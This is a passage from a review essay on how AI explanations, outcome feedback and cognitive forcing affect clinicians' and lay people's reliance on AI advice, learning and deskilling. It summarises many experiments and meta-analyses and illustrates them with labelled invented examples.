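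Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. Two loan applicants with identical records may get the same prediction, and one may repay while the other defaults. No lender could have known which prediction to follow. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when people follow whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, given what they know. This standard is fairer to the individual expert, but researchers still need to look separately at the cases where the model was wrong.

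Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only when the explanation reveals the answer. An explanation can also help through how it relates to the rest of the case, or by showing people when to trust their own information. The lactate explanation is the same for patients with and without sepsis, so it cannot be used to verify the answer, but it still raises accuracy by 18 points.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) is a better counterexample than the hotel reviews. It reports that showing similar examples helped people and the AI together outperform either alone on prediction tasks, while showing important features increased overreliance. A similar example can make an answer more or less likely but can't verify it. The hotel reviews are weaker evidence because participants never came close to the model's 87% accuracy, and Fok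 and Weld accept that explanations can raise accuracy by making people defer to a better model.

Part of the disagreement is over what "verify" means. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so an explanation only has to make checking easier. The lactate explanation arguably does that, because it shows the clinician where to look. But if any useful pointer counts as verification, the theory is close to the claim that explanations help when they help people find out whether the AI is right, which few would dispute.

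Taken strictly, the theory implies that explanations will rarely help in medicine, where proof often has to wait for a biopsy or a blood culture. The decision-theoretic view is less pessimistic but requires more preparation. Guo and colleagues recommend first recording the decisions people make without explanations, to find out what they overlook. A hospital that did this might learn that its clinicians rarely check why lactate is raised, and could then test an explanation that prompts them to check.

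## Helping experts to check the model instead of agreeing with it

A hospital that tests an explanation needs to know whether its clinicians are checking the model or just agreeing with it more often. It can't tell from overall accuracy, because clinicians who agree more with a model that is usually right will usually score higher.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

The remedy is to split the cases by whether the model was right. Correct adherence means following the model when it is right, and correct overriding means rejecting it when it is wrong. In an invented example, clinicians answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, and the model is right about 75 of them.

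| What clinicians see | Followed right advice (of 75) | Overrode wrong advice (of 25) | Agreed with the model (of 100) | Right overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 60 | 15 | 70 | 75 |
| With an explanation that persuades | 66 | 9 | 82 | 75 |
| With an explanation that helps them check | 66 | 18 | 73 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation makes clinicians agree more often with both right and wrong predictions. They gain six correct answers and lose six, so their total doesn't change. The explanation in the last row barely changes how often they agree, but they are right about nine more patients.

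We can therefore infer very little from agreement alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why. If a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could range from 33%, if they override only right advice, to 100%, if they override only wrong advice.

Experiments that ask for an answer before showing the advice can also distinguish people who changed their answer because of the advice from those who already agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures for this. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out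 of those where the person was right at first and the model was wrong.

For example, after seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons who read brain scans switched to the right answer in 36 of 94 possible cases (38%) and kept their own right answer in 42 of 50 (84%). So the model rarely misled them but often failed to help.

Neither measure counts cases where the expert and the model start with the same wrong answer. An explanation that led a doctor to notice a shared mistake would be especially valuable, but it would not change either figure.

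Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people. Most of the experiments below also used lay people.

### Confidence without accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students in scientific and technical subjects an AI's help in stages as they solved visual puzzles. The students first chose the panel that they thought completed a pattern. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and after seeing an explanation they could change it again. The explanation was either a heat map or a short text.

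| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 37.0 | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8 | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8 | 3.81 |

The prediction raised the students' accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation made them more confident, but it didn't improve their accuracy either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which could be chance.

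Like the neurosurgeons, the students may have been reluctant to change their minds because they had already answered twice. But Cohen and colleagues also gave similar puzzles to 100 other students, who answered each puzzle only once, and again found no significant gain over the prediction alone.

Their third experiment turned out very differently. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. They were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only ChatGPT-5's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its written explanation. With the explanation, they more often followed right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), as in the last row of the invented example.

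Fok and Weld's theory of verifiability offers a likely reason. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of the argument against the text. Medicine seldom allows this kind of check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a doctor can easily inspect a region flagged on a scan, but that checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

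The LSAT result also needs replicating. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw only four wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

### Advice from several types of data

Medical predictions often combine scans, laboratory results and notes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI advice that also combined several types of data, but about used cars. The 240 participants were adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each judged whether 16 cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, using photographs, specifications and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time.

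Some participants also saw GPT-5.1's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Half the participants saw written explanations.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice (%) | Overrode wrong advice (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8 | 43.8 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1 | 36.4 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 71.9 | 40.0 | 63.9 |
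| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4 | 35.4 | 66.9 |

Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the share of right decisions, which is the same as accuracy. Explanations raised it by 2.1 points for participants who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate verdicts. Explanations made people follow right advice significantly more often, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

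The change from the first row to the last, which adds both kinds of information, shows where the gain came from. Participants followed right advice 9.6 points more often and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. Because the model was right three-quarters of the time, accuracy rose by

0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points.

The same changes in behaviour would have added 0.6 points if the model had been right only half the time. All four groups scored below the 75% that a participant would have got by copying every verdict.

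Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, it reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share a mistake. A doctor who sees one model reach matching conclusions from a scan and from blood tests could easily count them as two independent opinions.

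### What people bring to an explanation

People interpret an explanation in light of what they already believe. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 26 volunteers thought aloud while using an AI to guess people's incomes or professions. Most had experience with machine learning, and the tasks required no special knowledge. One volunteer who knew that truck drivers can be paid well ignored a prediction that contradicted this. When a prediction matched a strong hunch, volunteers sometimes decided without looking at the explanation.

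Volunteers with weak hunches read the explanations more closely for signs of a mistake. If they found none, they tended to accept the prediction. An explanation can also change how people understand the prediction. One volunteer saw the prediction "professor" beside highlighted medical words, decided the person might be a professor of medicine, and accepted it.

Highlighting also changed how people read. One volunteer described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. Showing similar past cases interfered less with reading, since people could study the new case first. People also had a clear warning when the AI had been wrong about those past cases.

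Clinicians also compare the AI's advice with what they already think. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians considered an AI's recommendations for treating sepsis, and eight expected it to follow existing guidelines. One clinician, convinced a patient needed fluids, said "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". Some of the more experienced clinicians judged the advice by whether it matched their own practice.

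In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, a clinician said they would probably open an explanation only if the AI's risk rating differed from their own feeling about the patient. The neurosurgeons also asked for heat maps more often when they disagreed with the model. Checking explanations only after a disagreement saves time, but explanations will then rarely expose a mistake that the doctor and the model share.

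In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink. But people may not know what has influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, and adding a simple list of important features did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors said they found the explanations was unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

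### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people tend to go along with an explanation, one response is to make them think before they see it, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

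Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list four versions for AI advice:

- The person answers first, then sees the prediction and may revise the answer.
- The person has to wait, for example for 30 seconds, before the prediction appears.
- The prediction appears only if the person asks for it.
- The person sees the explanation but never the prediction.

Raees and Papangelis count cognitive forcing among the few methods that have improved appropriate reliance, but that judgement rests mostly on studies of lay people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three cognitive forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

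Experts can still be influenced by an AI's estimate if they make their own first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts made an estimate from a tissue sample, then a final one with AI support. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as their own first estimate did, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. The study treats this as a bias, but giving equal weight to an equally good second opinion is reasonable. It becomes a problem when experts give the AI's bad estimates as much weight as its good ones.

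Experts who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's advice may then ignore it even when it is good. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who answered first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Users are also often frustrated by the most effective methods of forcing them to think for themselves, so doctors might switch these methods off if they can.

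In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen report recent results for 70 clinicians who diagnosed cases with either conventional resources or a customised version of GPT-4. The AI gave its opinion either before or after the clinician, then wrote a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician went first and 75% with conventional resources.

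The trial gives no sign that answering first made clinicians more accurate. Those who answered first took slightly longer per case (688 seconds against 631), but the difference was not significant. Every clinician who used the AI also received the summary, so we can't tell from the trial whether the summary helped.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI in the trial also often repeated the clinician's thinking when it went second, despite being told to reason on its own. When this happened, the clinician did not get an independent second opinion. Developers could avoid this by having the AI finish its own diagnosis before it sees the clinician's.

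### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues for a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most systems recommend an answer and give reasons for it. In his alternative, evaluative AI, a doctor picks a possible diagnosis and the program shows the evidence for and against it. The doctor can then do the same for other diagnoses, and the program need not recommend any of them. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as when an organisation has to make a large number of decisions.

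Alvarez-Melis and colleagues measure evidence using the "weight of evidence", which is positive when a finding is more probable under one diagnosis than under another and negative when it is less probable. With base-2 logarithms, each positive unit doubles the odds of the first diagnosis relative to the second, and each negative unit halves them.

The table gives invented weights for a patient with fever, low blood pressure, raised lactate and a falling blood count.

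| Finding | Sepsis over an ordinary viral fever | Sepsis over heavy bleeding in someone with a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 0 |
| Low blood pressure | +3 | 0 |
| Raised lactate | +3 | 0 |
| Falling blood count | 0 | −4 |
| Total | +6 | −4 |

Suppose that, before any of these findings, an ordinary viral fever is 16 times as likely as sepsis, and sepsis is 16 times as likely as bleeding with a virus. The findings double the odds of sepsis over a viral fever six times, which makes sepsis four times as likely as the fever. They also halve the odds of sepsis over bleeding four times, which makes those two equally likely. To compare sepsis with bleeding, the table would direct the doctor to the blood count, which the sepsis score did not include.

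Adding the weights is correct only if each one takes account of the findings before it. Low blood pressure and raised lactate often occur together, so lactate tells a doctor less once they know the pressure is low. If its weight then falls from +3 to +1, the total for the first comparison is +4, and sepsis is only as likely as a viral fever. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues include this adjustment in their formula:

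total weight = Σ log [ P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h) / P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h′) ]

where h and h′ are the two diagnoses and the findings are e₁, e₂ and so on. Many programs skip the adjustment because the extra probabilities are hard to estimate.

The method also displays the starting odds separately, which is useful because even experts often neglect how common a disease is. But when Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who had used the method, some struggled with the idea of prior probabilities, so doctors might need training too.

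### Testing evaluative AI

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 lay people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw those weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three prices, also without the prediction. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

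| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions (%) | 82.2 | 58.7 | 75.6 |
| Agreed with wrong predictions (%) | 73.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Difference (points) | 8.3 | 4.5 | 22.3 |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The difference between the first two rows measures how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. When people saw the evidence for a prediction but not the prediction itself, they agreed less often with right and wrong predictions alike. When they saw the evidence for every price, they told right from wrong much better and took about the same time. This is one of the few results in which a different kind of explanation improved people's judgement instead of just making them agree more or less often.

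The comparison favours evaluative AI because the model was wrong so often. But withholding a very good model's recommendation can make people less accurate. Suppose people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time. Those who saw the prediction would choose the right price for at least 74% of houses, just from following correct predictions. Those who saw evidence for every price would do so for at most 73%, even if they found the right price every time they rejected a wrong prediction.

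The model's evidence can also be wrong, and then it will mislead even people who weigh it carefully. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly towards a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium. Le and colleagues suggest letting experts discount findings they know to be irrelevant, such as dense hair in a photograph of a mole.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to skin cancer images, using named visual features as the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A comparison of doctors' accuracy with such a tool and with an ordinary recommendation is missing. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It suggests reserving the approach for important decisions where the expert has time to explore the options.

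### Correcting likely misreadings

A smaller change is to keep the explanation and add a note about what people tend to get wrong. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation, chosen to correct what readers wrongly infer from the first. A doctor who sees that glucose mattered most in predicting diabetes for one patient might assume that it matters most for everybody. A sentence saying that the explanation applies only to this patient would address that, but nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out.

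Their procedure is to write down what the first explanation does and doesn't convey, decide which gap readers are most likely to fill wrongly, and look for an explanation that covers it. They express the value of a second explanation Y, given the first explanation X, as

gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with X. Some overlap is useful, because readers have to see how the two fit together.

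If the sepsis alarm showed that the score would have been 0.40 with normal blood pressure, a doctor wouldn't try to calculate this by subtracting a Shapley value.

But a second explanation can cause a new misreading. In another example, Xuan and colleagues imagine a patient who sees that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted risk of heart attack and concludes that lowering it would be enough. They suggest adding a counterfactual in which slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise change the prediction. This shows that several factors work together in the model, but a patient could easily take it as medical advice.

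Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on users. It would give users more to read, and there is reason for caution because clinicians in the breast cancer study became less accurate as explanations grew more detailed.

### Warnings about error

The easiest approach is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using an invented disease. In their first experiment, 175 university students classified 60 tissue samples with an AI's help, then 25 without it. A sample was positive if it had more cells of one particular colour. The AI's mistakes were all of the same type.

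One group of students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The two statements are equivalent, but students who read about the errors were less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to keep making the AI's type of mistake when they later worked alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and biases in AI also reduced these later mistakes.

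The warning gave only partial protection. In the third experiment, people who had read it still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI. The task was easy to do well unaided, so the AI could improve accuracy only slightly but could reduce it a lot. If a model is better than its users, a warning could also reduce their accuracy by making them reject good advice.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors even after much longer preparation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for only one of the two groups. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. A biased model also lowered clinicians' accuracy in the *JAMA* study, despite its heat maps.

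## Pooled results and the effect of feedback

Most of the experiments described so far are too small to detect a modest benefit from an explanation. A meta-analysis is more likely to detect one because it combines many experiments into a single estimate. It also accounts for the size and precision of each effect, unlike the count of positive results in the review of 51 imaging studies.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. They measured effects using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for small samples.

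People with an AI did better than people alone, an effect called augmentation (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one. But people with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, so synergy was negative (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The augmentation figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a benefit over unaided people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

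Explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into them. But their analysis is a crude test of explanations, because it treats all kinds alike and compares conditions with and without an explanation even when these come from different experiments on different tasks. The results also varied greatly, and almost none of that variation was due to sampling error.

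### Who is better alone

Synergy depended much more on whether people or the AI did better alone. It was 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) where people were better and −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks that used the same screen design and equally accurate AIs, both from a study by Cabrera and colleagues.

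| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |

The second task is harder to improve. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then when only one of them is right, it is the person 61% of the time for birds but only 31% of the time for hotel reviews. People who overrule the AI on hotel reviews will therefore usually give up a right answer, unless they can recognise the exceptions.

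The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI models have improved greatly since then. The AI is probably now better alone on more professional tasks. GPT-4 was already more accurate than any group of radiologists who used it. The meta-analysis also mixes doctors with students and crowdworkers. The type of participant made no significant difference, but doctors and crowdworkers usually did different tasks, so this is little evidence of whether expertise matters.

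### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). Only ten of the 74 papers included any conditions with feedback.

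| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| All conditions with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All conditions without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |

The abstract describes the first row as positive synergy, but that row's interval includes zero. There is stronger evidence that the first two rows differ, by an estimated 0.60 (0 to 0.94). The data from conditions with explanations are about 21 times as probable if feedback matters as if it doesn't. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

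These results are correlational, because none of the experiments randomly assigned whether people got feedback. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn, or tasks at which people beat the AI. The second possibility is serious because the gap in effect size between those tasks and the rest was a full unit of g in the original meta-analysis. To check for such confounds, Berger and colleagues added to their analysis, one at a time, the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The effects stayed in the same direction, but this check can't rule out several factors acting together, or unrecorded factors. The 24 effect sizes also come from at most ten papers, so one or two unusual studies could have a large influence.

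Most of the studies reported only average performance over the whole session. If people improved during the session, the average would understate how well they were doing by the end. Berger and colleagues could examine this in three studies, and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

### Learning which reasons to trust

Berger and colleagues propose that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable, and that explanations give them something to link its successes and failures to. For example, if half of a sepsis alarm's alerts cite raised lactate and are right 40% of the time, while the other half cite low blood pressure and are right 90% of the time, clinicians who see both the explanations and the outcomes could learn to trust the blood pressure alerts more.

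A doctor who sees the alerts without reasons can learn from feedback that they are right 65% of the time, so it seems best to treat every patient. A doctor who sees the reasons but never learns the outcomes can't discover that one reason is less reliable. With both, a doctor can learn to withhold treatment after a lactate alert, and will then be right in

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%

of cases. An ideal reasoner would know these rates from the start and gain nothing from the explanation, but a real doctor has to learn them.

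This learning can be slow. If the rates are 40% and 90%, about ten alerts of each kind would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If they are 40% and 60%, more than 90 of each would be needed, far more than participants see in a typical experiment.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, randomised both feedback and explanations in two online experiments with 1,511 lay people. Participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Some saw a local explanation from LIME, some a global explanation, and some neither. Half the conditions included outcome feedback.

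Feedback made people follow the AI more. It also made their estimates more accurate in the first experiment, but not significantly in the second. In this, the most direct test of whether explanations help, explanations did not improve accuracy, and combining them with feedback brought no extra benefit.

The test was not very favourable, though, because only ten couples counted towards the results, and whether two people want a second date is hard to predict from their ratings of each other. Participants also seem to have overreacted to single outcomes. With feedback, the share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. After the AI's advice made one estimate worse, participants tended to trust it less on the next couple.

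### Which professionals find out whether they were right

Feedback helps most when it is accurate and quick, and when the case contains clues that predict the outcome. Many professionals get good feedback on only some of their decisions.

| Judgement | When the answer usually arrives | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist predicts a drop in blood oxygen | Within minutes | Whether it would have dropped without treatment |
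| Dermatologist suspects a melanoma | Days or weeks, after a biopsy | Whether a mole left in place was dangerous |
| Fraud analyst approves a card payment | Weeks, if the cardholder disputes it | Whether a blocked payment was genuine |
| Radiologist clears a screening mammogram | Months or years, if a cancer appears | Whether an early cancer was already visible |
| Bank analyst suspects money laundering | Often never | Whether any laundering took place |

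Experts can learn the wrong lesson from the gaps in the last column. A dermatologist who removes only the moles that an AI flags will find out about its false alarms but may not hear about the melanomas it missed. Sepsis is difficult in a different way, because a patient who recovers on antibiotics may never have had it.

Even when outcomes become known, one clinician may see too few of them to notice a pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of a commercial sepsis model used by hundreds of American hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out these rates. A hospital could give them better feedback by collecting the outcomes and reporting how often each kind of alert was right, or by having them practise on old cases with confirmed diagnoses.

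### Learning from explanations

An explanation might also teach experts something they can use later without the AI. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* with lay people, who judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each fact about food, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat, came up in three questions. People answered the first unaided, the second with help and the third unaided.

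The table shows how much people improved between the two unaided questions, as a share of the possible improvement. Each row is a separate experiment comparing one kind of AI support with two kinds of feedback that involved no AI.

| AI support | Learned with AI support | Learned from "correct" or "not quite" | Learned from the same feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
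| Own answer first, then both | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People who got a recommendation and an explanation did better while they had that help, but learned no more than people who were only told whether their answers were right. Answering before seeing the recommendation, a form of cognitive forcing, didn't help them learn either. People learned much more when they saw the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves, and a replication confirmed this.

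The last two columns provide some experimental support for combining explanations with feedback. In all three experiments, people learned significantly more when the feedback came with an explanation. But these explanations stated general facts about food, which also apply to the next meal. A bar chart of what raised one patient's score may not contain anything as easy to apply to the next patient. The AI was also always right, and the final test took place within the same short session.

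If the AI had been wrong, people might have learned its mistakes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which incorrect explanations made people worse at the task even after they stopped working with the AI.

### Explaining a likely mistake

People can learn even when they see an AI's recommendation, if the explanation addresses what they are likely to get wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 online workers to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and abilities. Ordinary explanations gave reasons why the AI's choice was suitable, while contrastive explanations gave reasons why it was better than the exercise a lay person would probably choose.

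To find that exercise, Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on other people's unaided choices. For each aspect k of an exercise, such as its intensity, they then calculated

Δₖ = wₖ [ gₖ(AI's choice) − gₖ(likely human choice) ]

where gₖ measures how well the exercise suits the person and wₖ is the weight that an expert gives to that aspect. The contrastive explanation covered only the aspects on which the two exercises differed, and GPT-4 turned these into sentences.

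Participants answered five questions unaided, 14 with the AI and five more unaided. On the last five, adjusting for their starting scores, they were right 47% of the time if they had seen contrastive explanations, 39% if they had seen ordinary ones and 32% if they had worked without an AI throughout. The 8-point advantage over ordinary explanations was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question per person. Participants scored 41% when the contrastive explanation used a random alternative instead of a likely mistake. This 6-point difference was only marginally significant, so it isn't clear how much predicting the mistake adds.

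Contrastive explanations did not make people better at rejecting bad advice while they were using the AI. People followed 58% of its wrong recommendations with both contrastive and ordinary explanations. The experiment had no group that saw recommendations alone.

A doctor would probably want an explanation that contrasts the AI's prediction with the diagnosis they had in mind, for example by showing why it predicted sepsis rather than a viral fever. Predicting which diagnosis a doctor has in mind may be harder than predicting a lay person's choice of exercise. No experiment has tested whether experts learn from such explanations in their own field.

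*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) tries to explain why some kinds of help teach more than others. The theory applies where people receive a correct explanation from another source after each answer. It proposes that people remember mainly the checks they made themselves, so they could learn more from an AI they believe to be fallible than from one they believe is always right, because they would check it more often. The advantage should disappear when the task can't be done without checking. Trattner has so far tested these predictions only in simulations.

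### Medical students and trainees

Few studies have tested clinicians without the AI after a period of using it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes one by Cabitza and Vicente, in which 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses with an AI's advice alone, with its advice and confidence level, or with feedback on whether they and the AI had been right. The students then worked without the AI on 30 cases that depended on a criterion nobody had told them about. Cabitza and Vicente conclude that what students learned depended on the kind of support. But the right answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so students could have scored higher just by giving that answer more often.

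The evidence from formal training is mixed. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combined 12 randomised trials and found that AI-assisted training improved surgical and other invasive skills more than traditional teaching, but found no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a small but more encouraging trial, in which 12 residents learned to read breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with diagnostic software scored 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

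People may not notice when they have failed to learn. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that 27% of participants reported getting better at detecting false claims while their measured performance declined.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that doctors can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected polyps on the video but doesn't explain why. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without the software.

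*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to this study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one might expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled.

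Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI software. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Endoscopists | Before (%) | With the software (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
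| Six with more experience | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the software. Four of the seven found polyps in 37.5% of patients before using it and 38.8% afterwards, so there is little sign that these four learned anything lasting from it. The group as a whole seems to have kept more than half of its gain, mostly because the other three, who had found fewer polyps from the start, did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase.

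The study found no clear sign of lost skill either, but it can't rule it out. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, or a rise to about 31%. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors go back to working without the software.
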